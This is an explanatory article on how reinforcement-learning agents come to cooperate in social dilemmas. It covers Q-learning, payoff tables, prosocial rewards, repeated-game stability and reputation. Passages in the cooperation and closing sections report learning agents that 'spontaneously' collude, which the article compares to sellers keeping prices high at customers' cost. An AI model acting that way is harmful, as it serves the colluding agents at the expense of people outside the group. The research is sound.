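# Emergent cooperation in learning agents: can rewards make self-interested AI systems work together?

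## Background: learning agents, rewards and social dilemmas

Emergent cooperation is joint behaviour that learning agents acquire through training without being explicitly programmed to do it. For example, two simulated wolves may learn to hunt in complementary roles, one chasing the prey and the other cutting off its escape, when their designers supplied only a rule that awards points for captures. The subject draws on reinforcement learning, a family of methods for training software by trial and error, and game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. It matters in practice because AI systems now act alongside other AI systems. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) lists uses that range from trading million-dollar assets to advising military commanders. Many of these systems serve different owners, and they will work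 together only if their training or circumstances make cooperation advantageous.

### One hunter

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives numerical rewards and becomes more likely to choose the actions that earned more. The agent might be a program that steers one predator across a grid in pursuit of a fleeing prey. At every time step, it receives an observation, such as the contents of the squares ahead, and picks an action, such as stepping forward, turning or standing still. It then receives a reward, which is a single number, for example 1 when the predator touches the prey and 0 otherwise. The agent's policy is the rule by which it picks an action from what it observes. This rule usually gives probabilities, so an agent in a given spot might step forward 90% of the time and turn 10% of the time.

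Everything the agent cannot change at will belongs to its environment. In the textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, Sutton and Barto count even the calculation of the reward as part of the environment, because the reward defines the task. They also advise designers to reward the result they want, not the steps they think will lead to it. A chess program rewarded for taking pieces may learn to take pieces and lose the game. Similarly, if a designer rewards hunting wolves for standing close together, they will learn to do that, and the designer won't find out whether hunting rewards alone produce teamwork.

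What the agent learns to maximise is its return, the sum of all later rewards with distant ones counting for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after it, and γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much a future reward counts relative to an immediate one. Suppose a predator can catch something small alone at step 10 for a reward of 1, or wait for help and join a larger capture at step 30 for a reward of 2. With γ = 0.99, the lone catch is worth 0.91 and the joint one 1.49, so the predator does better to wait. With γ = 0.9, the figures are 0.39 and 0.09, and it does better alone. But in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, a DeepMind study that supplied much of the field's vocabulary, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) found that agents with higher discount factors behaved less cooperatively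 in both of the games they tried. In one of the games, the likely reason was that the benefit of knocking out a rival comes only later.

Their agents used Q-learning, a common method that is simple enough to follow by hand. The agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return it can expect from taking action a in situation s. After each step it corrects the estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

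The term in brackets is the error, which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the new situation s′, minus the old estimate. The step size α sets how far the estimate moves. With α = 0.1, γ = 0.99 and estimates that start at zero, the first capture raises the value of "pounce when next to the prey" from 0 to 0.1. The next time the agent steps up to the prey, the value of that step rises from 0 to about 0.01, because it now leads to a situation with a positive value. Over many thousands of steps, value spreads backwards from the capture to the chase. The agent must also act at random some of the time to discover anything. Leibo and colleagues began with wholly random actions and gradually lowered the random share to one in ten. They also used a small neural network instead of a table of estimates, which lets the agent apply what it has learned to new situations.

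### A second learner

Now put another learning predator on the grid. The rules of the hunt stay as they were, but to the first agent they no longer appear fixed, because the result of its action depends on what the other agent does at the same moment:

P₁(s′ | s, a₁) = Σ π₂(a₂ | s) · T(s′ | s, a₁, a₂), summing over the second agent's actions a₂

T is the actual rule of the game. It gives the probability that situation s turns into s′ when the agents take actions a₁ and a₂, and it never changes. But training continually changes the second agent's policy, π₂, so P₁ changes too, and P₁ is all the first agent can learn about from its own experience. Suppose that driving the prey into a corner leads to a capture only if the partner blocks the way out. Early in training the partner happens to block it in 20% of hunts, so driving the prey yields 0.2 captures per attempt. Later the partner blocks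 it in 80% of hunts, and the yield rises to 0.8. An agent that tried driving the prey early and gave it up is relying on an estimate that is now out of date.

Researchers call this the moving target problem. Each agent's learning disturbs the other's, unlike a change such as shifting weather, which happens by itself. According to *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026), the effect is stronger when the agents know less about each other's policies. In the extreme case, called independent learning, each agent learns alone and treats the other agents as part of its environment. Leibo and colleagues chose this set-up deliberately and describe it as a form of bounded rationality, because the agents don't reason about how their partners learn. Each of their agents trained on a store of its latest 100,000 experiences, about a hundred episodes' worth, so it was always adapting to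 a slightly outdated version of its partner.

A self-interested agent is trained to maximise only its own reward; the term does not imply a motive or feeling. Such an agent can learn from individual or shared rewards. An individual reward goes only to the agent whose action earned it, while a shared reward goes to every member of a group when any member or the group as a whole succeeds. Sharing rewards brings the agent's interest closer to the group's, but makes it harder for the agent to work out whose action produced the reward, which is known as the credit assignment problem. If the work also reduces the reward of whoever does it, the agent may learn to free-ride, taking a share of the group's reward while leaving that work to others.

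### Coordination and cooperation

Working together can mean coordination, which is matching actions when interests agree, or cooperation, which is giving up a private gain for a joint one. *Teaming Up with AI* (Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) illustrates both with traffic. Drivers have to coordinate on which side of the road to use, and either side works. They also have to cooperate by staying on that side when crossing the line would get them past a slow lorry.

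Agents have the same interests only if they rank all outcomes identically. Two agents that both want a prize only one can win have opposite interests, whereas teammates who win or lose together have the same ones. Hammond and colleagues call failures among agents with the same goals miscoordination and failures among agents with different goals conflict. In a small experiment on miscoordination, they trained one copy of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI language model, on US driving customs, where drivers pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian customs, where they pull over to the left. The trained models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 without the training. Forty scenes are few, and the researchers created the clash deliberately, but neither model stood to gain from blocking an ambulance, so a common convention would have helped,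 rather than a better incentive.

The distinction also affects what to expect from stronger systems. Hammond and colleagues think miscoordination will tend to fade as AI systems get better at communicating and at predicting each other. They do not expect this of conflict, because the agents' objectives are at odds, and more capable agents could make it worse. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) similarly treats games of pure common interest as a first step that avoids the harder problem. Wolves hunting together usually face both problems. They have to settle who chases and who blocks, and each may have to pass up a quick catch to wait for the other.

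Cooperation is also not good in itself. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) points out that agents that get better at cooperating may harm those outside the group, and that some competition serves the public. For example, sellers who collude to keep prices high are cooperating in the sense defined above, because each gives up the sales it could win by undercutting the others, but their customers pay more.

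### Greed, fear and three small games

Game theorists study the pull between private and joint gain with tables of payoffs. Two players each choose once, at the same time, to cooperate or defect. Four numbers then describe a symmetric game:

- R, the reward each receives when both cooperate
- P, the punishment each receives when both defect
- S, the "sucker" payoff to a player who cooperates while the other defects
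- T, the temptation payoff to a player who defects while the other cooperates

In a social dilemma, agents do better if they all cooperate than if they all defect, but greed or fear gives each one a reason to defect. Leibo and colleagues state this as four conditions on a two-player game. Each player receives R if both cooperate and P if both defect. If only one cooperates, the cooperator receives S and the defector receives T. Mutual cooperation must be better for a player than mutual defection (R > P) and better than being the lone cooperator (R > S). It must also be better than taking turns exploiting each other (2R > T + S). Finally, there must be at least one reason to defect: greed (T > R), where a player gains by defecting on a cooperator, or fear (P > S), where a player avoids a loss by defecting on a defector.

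Their three standard games use almost the same numbers and create quite different problems.

| Game | R | S | T | P | Greed (T − R) | Fear (P − S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag Hunt | 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Chicken | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

It helps to ask what a player should do who expects the partner to cooperate with probability p.

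In the Stag Hunt, two hunters can catch a stag together, or either can catch smaller game alone. If a partner cooperates with probability p, cooperating earns 4p on average and defecting earns 3p + (1 − p), or 2p + 1, so cooperating is better when p is above one half. An agent gains nothing by defecting against a partner who is certain to cooperate, but it risks earning nothing if it cooperates and its partner doesn't. With these payoffs, a partner who chooses at random cooperates half the time, which makes the two choices equally good on average. In a simulated hunt, however, agents that move at random will seldom catch a stag together, so an untrained agent may learn to hunt alone well before its partner is able to help.

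Chicken is named after a contest in which two drivers speed towards each other, each hoping the other will swerve. Swerving counts as cooperation. If the partner cooperates with probability p, swerving earns 3p + (1 − p), or 2p + 1, on average, and driving on earns 4p. The advice therefore reverses, and an agent does better to defect if its partner will probably cooperate and to cooperate if its partner will probably defect. Chicken involves greed, because driving on when the other driver swerves earns 4 instead of 3, but no fear, because swerving alone still earns 1 and a crash earns 0.

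In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player whose partner cooperates with probability p can expect to earn 3p by cooperating and 4p + (1 − p), or 3p + 1, by defecting. Defecting is better by exactly 1 whatever the partner does. *Understanding Agent Cooperation* (Leibo, Lanctot and colleagues, 2017) gives the traditional story, which has the same structure. Two suspects serve one year each if both keep silent and two years each if both testify, but if only one testifies, that one goes free and the other serves three. Testifying saves a suspect one year whatever the other does, but if both testify, each serves a year more than if both had kept silent.

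These differences determine what a reward would have to change. In the Stag Hunt, it may be enough to make each agent's partner more predictable. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, even certainty that the partner will cooperate does not help, because an agent gets its highest payoff by defecting against a cooperator. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026) describes how independent learners in such dilemmas each improve only their own return while all adapting at once, and often end up in mutual defection unless somebody alters the rewards or incentives. Real agents may also face unequal payoffs, so *Fairness over Equality* (2026) writes the conditions separately for each agent, indexing R, P, S and T by agent.

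### From a hunt to a payoff table

Leibo and colleagues objected to the one-choice games because real dilemmas stretch over time, cooperation is a property of a whole policy and comes in degrees, each player sees something of what the other is starting to do, and no player sees everything. They introduced the sequential social dilemma, in which cooperating or defecting takes a whole course of behaviour, as it does in a hunt, instead of one choice.

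In Wolfpack, one of their two games, two wolves chase a prey around a grid for episodes of 1,000 steps, each choosing among eight actions such as stepping, turning and standing still. When either wolf touches the prey, every wolf within a set distance, the capture radius, receives a reward. Each wolf receives more if both are inside the radius than a wolf would for a lone capture, on the premise that two can guard a carcass against scavengers. The reward is therefore partly shared, since a wolf can receive it without touching the prey, but only if it is within the radius.

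The researchers reduced such a game to four numbers to find out which dilemma it contains, if any. They first trained wolves where the radius and the bonus for joint captures were large, and treated the resulting policies as cooperators. They trained others where both were small and treated those as defectors. They then paired policies from the two pools (cooperator with cooperator, cooperator with defector, and defector with defector) and had each pair play an episode of the version of the game under study. They recorded each wolf's return according to its own type and its partner's, and repeated this until the four averages settled. R is the average return of a cooperator paired with a cooperator, S that of a cooperator paired with a defector, T that of a defector paired with a cooperator, and P that of a defector paired with a defector.

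Formally, a sequential social dilemma is a game with many situations and two non-overlapping sets of policies, one counted as cooperation and the other as defection, where the expected returns R, P, S and T satisfy the four conditions above from at least one situation. The two sets need not cover all possible policies. In Gathering, the researchers' other game, two agents collect apples and can knock each other out for a while with a beam. The researchers measured defection by how often an agent fired the beam, and policies with a middling rate may belong to neither set.

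The general technique is known as empirical game-theoretic analysis. *Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2024), a survey, stresses that the cells of the payoff table are estimates with sampling error. One small example in it uses 10,000 simulations of all the distinct combinations of strategies. The number of combinations to simulate grows quickly, from four with two agents and two policies to 100,000 with five agents and ten policies.

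Such a table describes only the policies used to build it. If a third way of hunting would beat both the cooperators and the defectors, the table does not show it, and a game can look safer than it is. The table also omits how hard each behaviour is to learn. Leibo and colleagues found versions of both Gathering and Wolfpack whose tables are Prisoner's Dilemmas. But defecting is harder to learn in Gathering, where aiming a beam at a moving rival takes more skill than picking apples, while cooperating is harder to learn in Wolfpack, where hunting as a pair takes more skill than hunting alone. Two games with the same table can therefore push learners in opposite directions.

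### What can change after training

Agents learn to cooperate under particular payoffs and with particular partners, and either may change. The mildest change is to rescale the payoffs. Multiplying every payoff in the Prisoner's Dilemma by ten makes greed and fear ten times larger, but neither changes sign and the better choice stays the same at every p, so in theory behaviour should not change. However, *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) reports that the choices of language models, the systems behind chatbots, shift with the size of the numbers. Adding a constant to the rewards can change behaviour even in theory. An exercise in *Finite Markov Decision Processes* shows that adding the same amount c to every reward makes no difference when a task runs forever, since the value of every situation rises by the same c/(1 − γ). But in a hunt that ends with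 the capture, adding a small bonus to every step rewards the wolves for letting the prey run.

Changing the order of the payoffs has a larger effect, because it turns one game into another. If T in the Stag Hunt above rises from 3 to 5 and the other payoffs stay the same, all the conditions for a social dilemma still hold, but greed rises from −1 to 1, making the game a Prisoner's Dilemma. Wolves that had learned to trust each other under the old payoffs would, if they kept learning, find that they could get a higher reward by deserting.

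The partner can also change while the payoffs stay the same. Agents often train by self-play, against copies of themselves, and may settle on habits that unfamiliar agents don't share. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) separates the two kinds of change by dividing every test scenario into a substrate (the rules of the interaction) and a background population (the other agents in it). An agent may cope with new rules but fail with new partners, or the reverse. As in the example of the two driving models, a new partner can cause problems without being selfish.

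Some partners, however, will exploit an agent that cooperates unconditionally, earning more at its expense. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) calls an agent robust against exploitation if it stops cooperating once it has evidence that the other does not cooperate. This is a form of reciprocity, which means making one's cooperation depend on how the partner has behaved. It works on selfish partners because they lose reward when cooperation ends. A saboteur is trained to lower the others' returns whatever this does to its own, so withdrawing cooperation may limit the damage it does but gives it no reason to stop.

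## What theory predicts about self-interested learners

In the Stag Hunt from the payoff table, hunting pays if the partner is more than 50% likely to hunt too. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, work out the threshold for other payoffs. They write h for R (joint hunting), g for S (hunting alone), c for T (foraging while the partner hunts) and m for P (joint foraging), with h > c ≥ m > g. If the agent expects its partner to hunt with probability p, hunting earns ph + (1 − p)g on average and foraging earns pc + (1 − p)m. Hunting is therefore better when

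p(h − c) > (1 − p)(m − g)

The left side is the expected gain from joining a partner who turns up, and the right side is the expected loss from counting on one who doesn't. The two are equal at

p* = (m − g) / (h − c + m − g)

Suppose h = 2, c = m = 1 and g = −1, so that foraging always earns 1 and the stag gores anyone who hunts alone. Hunting then has the higher expected payoff only if the partner hunts with probability above p* = 2/3. An agent that puts this probability at 60% expects 0.8 from hunting and 1 from foraging, so it forages, although both agents would earn twice as much by hunting together.

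### Basins of attraction

This game has two stable outcomes in which each agent sticks to one action: both hunt or both forage. Each is a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies from which no agent can gain by changing its own policy alone. To see which one learners reach, Peysakhovich and Lerer use a simple model. Each agent starts with a belief about how likely its partner is to hunt and takes the action that looks better, then raises that belief if the partner hunted and lowers it if the partner foraged. If both agents start above p*, both hunt, each grows more confident, and they keep hunting. If both start below p*, the same process keeps them foraging. If one starts above and the other below, the result depends on how quickly each updates its belief.

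An outcome's basin of attraction is the set of starting points that lead to it. If the two agents' starting beliefs are independent and equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, both exceed 2/3 in one case out of nine, both fall short in four, and only one exceeds it in the other four. The outcome in these split cases depends on the learning rule. *Average Case Performance of Replicator Dynamics in Potential Games* (2014) uses replicator dynamics, a standard model in which the probability of an action grows in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the agent's average. In a Stag Hunt with the same threshold of 2/3, about 26% of all starting points lead to joint hunting and the rest lead to foraging.

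Game theorists call the outcome with the larger basin risk-dominant. In this two-player game, hunting is risk-dominant if p* is below one half and foraging is if p* is above it. (A footnote in Peysakhovich and Lerer reverses these conditions.) *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting* (2021) applies an equivalent test, which multiplies the losses each player would take by being the only one to leave an equilibrium. The product is 1 × 1 = 1 for hunting and 2 × 2 = 4 for foraging, so foraging is risk-dominant. The same study also sets the payoff for hunting alone at −2, −6 and −10, which by the formula above raises p* to 3/4, 7/8 and 11/12. The payoff for hunting together stays the same, and a pair that hunts together never receives the penalty for hunting alone, but learners become less likely to reach that outcome as the penalty grows.

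Random errors can strengthen this effect. Under replicator dynamics, the starting point permanently determines the outcome. But *Effects of sampling interaction partners and competitors in evolutionary games* (2018) explains that in a finite population whose members occasionally switch strategies at random, the standard result is that only the risk-dominant outcome survives in the long run.

The safe choice can hold up better when a partner's behaviour changes, though. In *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026), pairs of agents with varying degrees of built-in risk aversion trained on a 9 × 9 grid. The most cautious pairs settled on hare and earned about 20 as a team, while the least cautious settled on stag and earned about 60. When the researchers disturbed the partner's behaviour, the stag hunters' returns dropped sharply, while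 the hare hunters kept most of theirs.

### One prosocial agent

A designer who can't change the game may still be able to change what an agent learns from. Peysakhovich and Lerer call an agent prosocial if its training reward mixes in its partner's:

(1 − w) × own reward + w × partner's reward

With w = 0 the agent is self-interested, with w = 1/2 it weighs both rewards equally, and with w = 1 it ignores its own. Putting the mixed rewards into the earlier comparison gives

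p* = [(m − g) − w(c − g)] / (h − c + m − g)

In the worked example, equal weights lower p* from 2/3 to 1/3 by changing two payoffs. Hunting alone counts as 0 instead of −1, because the partner's safe 1 offsets the agent's loss. Foraging while the partner hunts counts as 0 instead of 1, because the partner is gored and loses 1.

Their theorem shows that raising w for either agent enlarges the basin of joint hunting, and that p* reaches zero at a weight of (m − g)/(c − g), so that the agent hunts whatever it expects of its partner. One agent with this weight is enough to produce joint hunting, even if its partner is entirely self-interested. A partner that keeps learning will see the agent hunt reliably, become more than 2/3 sure that it will hunt, and start hunting for its own benefit.

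The required weight varies a good deal between games. In the worked example it is 1, so the guarantee applies only to an agent that ignores its own reward completely. Equal weights improve the odds of cooperation but do not guarantee it. If starting beliefs are random as before, both agents begin above their thresholds in two cases out of nine with one prosocial agent and in four out of nine with two. In the Stag Hunt from the payoff table, where h = 4, c = 3, m = 1 and g = 0, the required weight is only 1/3. A lone hunter helps its partner in that game, because foraging earns 3 beside a hunter and 1 beside another forager.

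Peysakhovich and Lerer tested the worked example with policy-gradient learners, which adjust the probabilities of their actions instead of estimating values first. They varied the loss from hunting alone and set w to 0 or 1/2. Self-interested pairs did badly when the loss was large. Making one agent prosocial helped almost as much as making both, though neither change guaranteed a joint hunt.

A designer who cares only about their own agent's earnings might therefore benefit from training it partly on its partner's reward. But this depends on the partner learning. If the partner forages regardless, an agent that always hunts loses 1 in every round, when it could have earned 1 by foraging. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, the agent would do even worse, because a partner that learns would come to exploit it.

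### Larger groups and harder hunts

The theorem covers two players. Peysakhovich and Lerer also tested groups of five agents, in which each agent chose one action per round and played it against everyone it was connected to. In a star network, where four agents connect only to a central one, making the central agent prosocial greatly raised the chance that the whole group hunted. In a fully connected network, a single prosocial agent had little influence.

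The threshold explains the difference. An outer agent in the star has only the centre as a partner, so once the centre hunts reliably, the outer agent is almost certain to have a partner who hunts. In the full network, each agent has four partners and can expect to gain from hunting only if at least two thirds of them hunt, which means at least three. If only one partner is committed to hunting, the agent still needs two more.

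The weak-link game is harder still. Each of five players chooses an effort from 0 to 5 and receives A × (the lowest effort in the group) − (its own effort). Everyone does best if all choose 5, but if one player chooses 0, the other four get nothing for their effort. Peysakhovich and Lerer found that agents coordinated poorly on the best outcome even when all five were prosocial and the multiplier A was high.

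A rough calculation suggests why. Suppose the other four players start out choosing at random. The chance that all of them choose 5 is (1/6)⁴, or 1 in 1,296, so moving from 4 to 5 raises a self-interested player's expected reward only if A exceeds 1,296. If a player gives equal weight to its own reward and the group's average, a unit of effort counts as a loss of 0.6 instead of 1, because it doesn't reduce the other four players' rewards. A must still exceed about 780, since prosocial rewards don't change the chance that the other four all start out choosing 5.

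Peysakhovich and Lerer also built games played over a sequence of moves on a 5 × 5 grid. In Harvest, an agent could pick a young plant for 1 point or wait for it to mature, after which picking it gave 2 points to both agents. One prosocial agent helped, because even agents moving at random often came across mature plants and learned the value of waiting. In the grid version of Stag Hunt, the stag chased the nearer agent, and both agents had to step on it at once to earn 5 points each. One prosocial agent made little difference in this game, because the agent being chased kept running into the stag while its partner was elsewhere, and learned to stay away. In another version the stag fled, and the agents never learned to hunt it because early in training they seldom reached it together.

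### Why one-shot learners defect

Better beliefs don't help in the Prisoner's Dilemma. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies a version called the donation game, in which an agent that cooperates gives up c so that its partner gains b, with b > c > 0. From here on, c means this amount, not the forager's payoff. If both agents cooperate, each gets R = b − c, and if both defect, each gets P = 0. If only one defects, it gets T = b and its partner gets S = −c. With b = 3 and c = 1, R = 2, S = −1, T = 3 and P = 0.

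Defecting saves c whatever the partner does. Playing many rounds doesn't change this for a Q-learner without memory, because it faces the same situation next time whichever action it takes now. Discounted future rewards therefore add the same amount to its value estimates for both actions, so the accurate value of cooperating is exactly c below that of defecting. Mutual defection is the only outcome in which both agents take their best action, however much they explore.

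### Cooperation in repeated play

Memory changes this. If each agent can see what both did in the previous round, it can learn a separate response to each of the four possible outcomes, so defecting in one round can affect what the partner does in the next.

Geng and colleagues call a pair of policies stable if, in every situation, the prescribed action has a strictly higher expected return than the alternative, given that both agents follow the policies afterwards. They prove that Q-learners with small step sizes return to a stable pair after a small disturbance. The same test works for actor–critic learning, in which one part of the agent estimates values and another adjusts the policy. When exploration is rare, their conditions for stability in the repeated donation game are as follows.

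| Strategy | Cooperates after | Stable if | With b = 3, c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always Defect | nothing | always | always |
| Grim Trigger | mutual cooperation | γ > c/b | γ > 1/3 |
| Win-Stay, Lose-Shift | mutual cooperation or mutual defection | γ > c/(b − c) | γ > 1/2 |
| Tit-for-Tat | the partner's cooperation | never | never |
| Always Cooperate | everything | never | never |

The two thresholds come from comparing what an agent earns by defecting once with what it earns by continuing to cooperate. With a discount factor γ of 0.6, two agents that keep cooperating each expect 2 + 0.6 × 2 + 0.36 × 2 + … = 5. Under Grim Trigger, one defection ends cooperation for good, so a defector gets 3 now and nothing afterwards. Under Win-Stay, Lose-Shift, the defector gets 3, both agents defect in the next round for 0, and then both return to cooperating, for a total of 3 + 0.36 × 5 = 4.8, slightly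 less than 5. With γ = 0.4, steady cooperation is worth 3.33. Grim Trigger still deters defection, because a defector earns only 3, but Win-Stay, Lose-Shift does not, because a defector earns 3.53. The milder punishment requires more patient agents, and if b is no more than twice c, it cannot deter defection however patient they are.

Tit-for-Tat, probably the best-known strategy for this game, copies the partner's last move. It is not in the stable set because an agent that plays it against a Tit-for-Tat partner will learn to do something else. If the agent cooperates now, it loses c and gains b in the next round, when the partner cooperates in return. Cooperating is therefore worth γb − c, whether the partner has just cooperated or just defected. With γ = 0.6, b = 3 and c = 1, this is 0.8, so the agent does better to cooperate even after a defection, when Tit-for-Tat would defect. It will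 learn to always cooperate, which makes it easy to exploit. If γ is below c/b, cooperating lowers the agent's return in every situation, and it will learn to always defect.

The result is different when agents choose between whole strategies instead of single moves. Geng and colleagues gave a population 100 strategies that react to the partner's last move, with b = 5 and c = 1. The population moved from Always Defect to Tit-for-Tat, then to a version of Tit-for-Tat that sometimes forgives a defection. It then cycled indefinitely among three strategies, with cooperation close to 100%.

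Exploration shifts the thresholds, because agents that sometimes act at random also defect by accident. In the worked case with one action in ten chosen at random, Geng and colleagues' formulas put the threshold for Win-Stay, Lose-Shift at about 0.65 instead of 0.5. Once more than about 23% of actions are random, no discount factor is high enough to make it stable. Grim Trigger also gains an upper limit and is stable only for γ between about 0.39 and 0.97. Above that limit, an agent is patient enough to gain by cooperating after a breakdown, in case its partner cooperates by accident in the same round and restores the old arrangement, so the threat of permanent punishment no longer holds. In the simulations, agents that began by defecting settled on Win-Stay, Lose-Shift.

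This strategy can be exploited by a partner that doesn't learn. Against an agent that always defects, it cooperates every other round, because it responds to mutual defection by trying cooperation again. With b = 3 and c = 1, it loses 0.5 a round on average, while the defector earns 1.5. A cooperating partner would earn 2, so a defector that can learn has a reason to change, but one that can't will keep defecting and earning 1.5.

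Leibo and colleagues found that agents with higher discount factors cooperated less, which is consistent with these conditions. A high discount factor only gives later consequences more weight, and in the repeated donation game defecting leads to later punishment rather than a gain.

### Early experiments with learners

Researchers tested Q-learners in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma well before this theory existed. In *Multiagent reinforcement learning in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Sandholm and Crites (1996) paired Q-learners either with a fixed Tit-for-Tat player or with another Q-learner. They varied how many past rounds an agent could see, whether it stored its estimates in a table or a recurrent neural network (one that carries information forward from earlier inputs), and how long it explored. Every learner found the best response to Tit-for-Tat but had difficulty against another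 learner, whose behaviour kept changing. Longer histories, tables and longer exploration gave the best results.

In the same project's other main experiment, four lifts in a simulated ten-storey building each had their own learning controller, but all the controllers received the same reward. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning and Adaptive Neural Networks* (Barto, 1996) reports that they outperformed the best control methods in the literature. The lift problem was vastly larger than the Prisoner's Dilemma, which has two actions, but the Prisoner's Dilemma was hard because the agents' rewards differed.

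Long exploration helped Sandholm and Crites's agents, but according to the theory, too much exploration destroys cooperation. Both can be true if exploration starts high and then falls. In Geng and colleagues' repeated-game simulations, the share of random actions fell from 100% to 1%.

Vassiliades, Cleanthous and Christodoulou (2011), in *Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, report that their Q-learners cooperated more with a low discount factor when they learned from substitute payoffs, which came from an evolutionary search for values that promote cooperation. The result looks like a harder case for the theory, but the substitutes also lowered the threshold for Win-Stay, Lose-Shift, which is (T − R)/(R − P). It fell from 1/6 under the original payoffs (T = 5, R = 4, P = −2) to about 0.04 under the substitutes (T = 3.81, R = 1.76, P = −44.82). The game was still a Prisoner's Dilemma, but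 the penalty for mutual defection was now so large that even short-sighted agents had enough reason to avoid it.

### Reputation, degrading environments and group size

Repeated play requires the same two agents to keep meeting. Geng and colleagues also consider a population whose members meet at random and carry a good or bad reputation. An agent learns its partner's reputation with probability q and otherwise assumes it is good. Under the simplest rule, called image scoring, cooperating makes an agent's reputation good and defecting makes it bad. Cooperating only with partners who appear good is then stable if

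γq > c/b

Suppose an agent can give up c to provide its partner with a benefit b. An agent that defects keeps c today, but with probability q its next partner finds out and withholds b. Cooperation can last only if the discount factor γ, the weight agents give to the next round's reward relative to today's, exceeds c/(qb). If b = 3, c = 1 and partners learn reputations half the time, γ must exceed 2/3. If they learn them a third of the time or less, cooperation can't last at any discount factor.

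The proof assumes that agents always defect against partners with a bad reputation and learn only how to treat those with a good one. This restriction is significant because image scoring rewards cooperation with anyone, so an agent that gains by helping a good partner also gains by helping a bad one. Agents free to choose would have reason to stop punishing, just as they do under Tit-for-Tat. More elaborate rules avoid the problem by letting an agent in good standing refuse to help a bad partner without losing its reputation. Geng and colleagues examine eight such rules, known as the leading eight, and find that cooperation is stable under all of them if γ > c/b and agents nearly always know each other's reputations.

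Agents may not need any information about each other if their surroundings respond to what they do. In another version of the donation game, cooperating yields a benefit of b_A when the environment is productive and only b_B when it is degraded. Mutual cooperation maintains the productive state or restores it, and any defection leads to the degraded one. Cooperating in both states is stable if

γ > c/(b_A − b_B)

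With c = 1, b_A = 3 and b_B = 1.5, cooperation holds only if γ exceeds 2/3. If the benefit in the degraded state, b_B, is 2 instead, the threshold rises to 1 and cooperation fails. Cooperation is therefore easier to sustain when defection does more damage. Because defection itself lowers later payoffs, even unconditional cooperation can be stable here, which it never is in the ordinary repeated game.

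Larger groups dilute that punishment. Suppose k agents can each pay c into a common pot, which the game multiplies by r_A in the productive state or r_B in the degraded one and divides equally. The chance of degradation equals the fraction of agents that defect, and recovery requires everyone to cooperate. Provided γ(r_A − r_B) is at least 1, cooperation in both states is stable if

k < r_A + γ(r_A − r_B)

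Geng and colleagues ran simulations with r_A = 2.8, r_B = 1.2 and γ = 0.999, for which the limit is about 4.4. Cooperation emerged in groups of three and became less common as groups grew. One defector adds a third to the chance of collapse in a group of three, but only a tenth in a group of ten.

That limit applies to agents that also cooperate in the degraded state. If they cooperate only while the environment is productive, collapse is permanent, as under Grim Trigger. Agents that are patient enough can then sustain cooperation in groups of any size. But the calculation assumes that agents never explore, and a single random defection during exploration could cause the collapse.

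### Cooperation from too little exploration

Simulated agents sometimes cooperate even without memory, reputation or a changing environment to make it worthwhile. In *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (2022), Q-learners without memory settled on mutual defection only when the gains from cooperating were small. When the gains were large, they moved in and out of cooperation in irregular cycles. These cycles can't have been retaliation, because the agents had no record of what their partners had done.

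Geng and colleagues explain how this happens in the one-shot donation game. While both agents prefer to cooperate, they seldom try defecting, so their estimate of its value is out of date and too low. When that estimate eventually rises above the estimate for cooperating, both agents switch. They then defect most of the time, mostly against each other, and the estimate for defecting falls quickly. The estimate for cooperating hardly changes because they rarely cooperate. The estimate for defecting soon drops below it, and the agents switch back. The two estimates stay close to equal, and the agents prefer cooperating most of the time.

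For two agents with identical starting estimates that are high enough, this state persists if the exploration rate ε, the share of actions chosen at random, satisfies

ε < 1 − √(c/b)

With b = 3 and c = 1, the limit is about 0.42. At ε = 0.1, cooperation is the preferred action about 97% of the time, so the behaviour looks almost the same as real reciprocity. But an agent could gain 1 in every round by defecting, and it keeps cooperating only because its estimates are wrong.

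Making one agent defect and checking whether its partner's next move changes would help distinguish Win-Stay, Lose-Shift from mistaken cooperation, because only agents that remember the last round can respond to the defection. Making the agents explore more would be a misleading test in this example. More exploration does end mistaken cooperation by making the agents' estimates accurate, but only at a rate of 0.42, and Win-Stay, Lose-Shift already breaks down at about 0.23.

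### Whether training reaches cooperation

A stability proof shows that agents will stay at a cooperative outcome once they are close to it, but not that they will get close. Always Defect is stable throughout the repeated donation game with fixed payoffs, and agents can easily get stuck there. *Learned Collusion* (2023) explains that an agent whose partner mostly defects will find, whenever it experiments, that defecting is the better response. *On the Emergence of Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2022) finds that when two Q-learners learn at the same time, cooperation emerges under narrower conditions than a standard stability analysis implies. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024) describes the cooperative equilibria as notoriously hard for agents to reach by maximising their own reward, and this difficulty motivates the design of agents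 that take their partner's learning into account.

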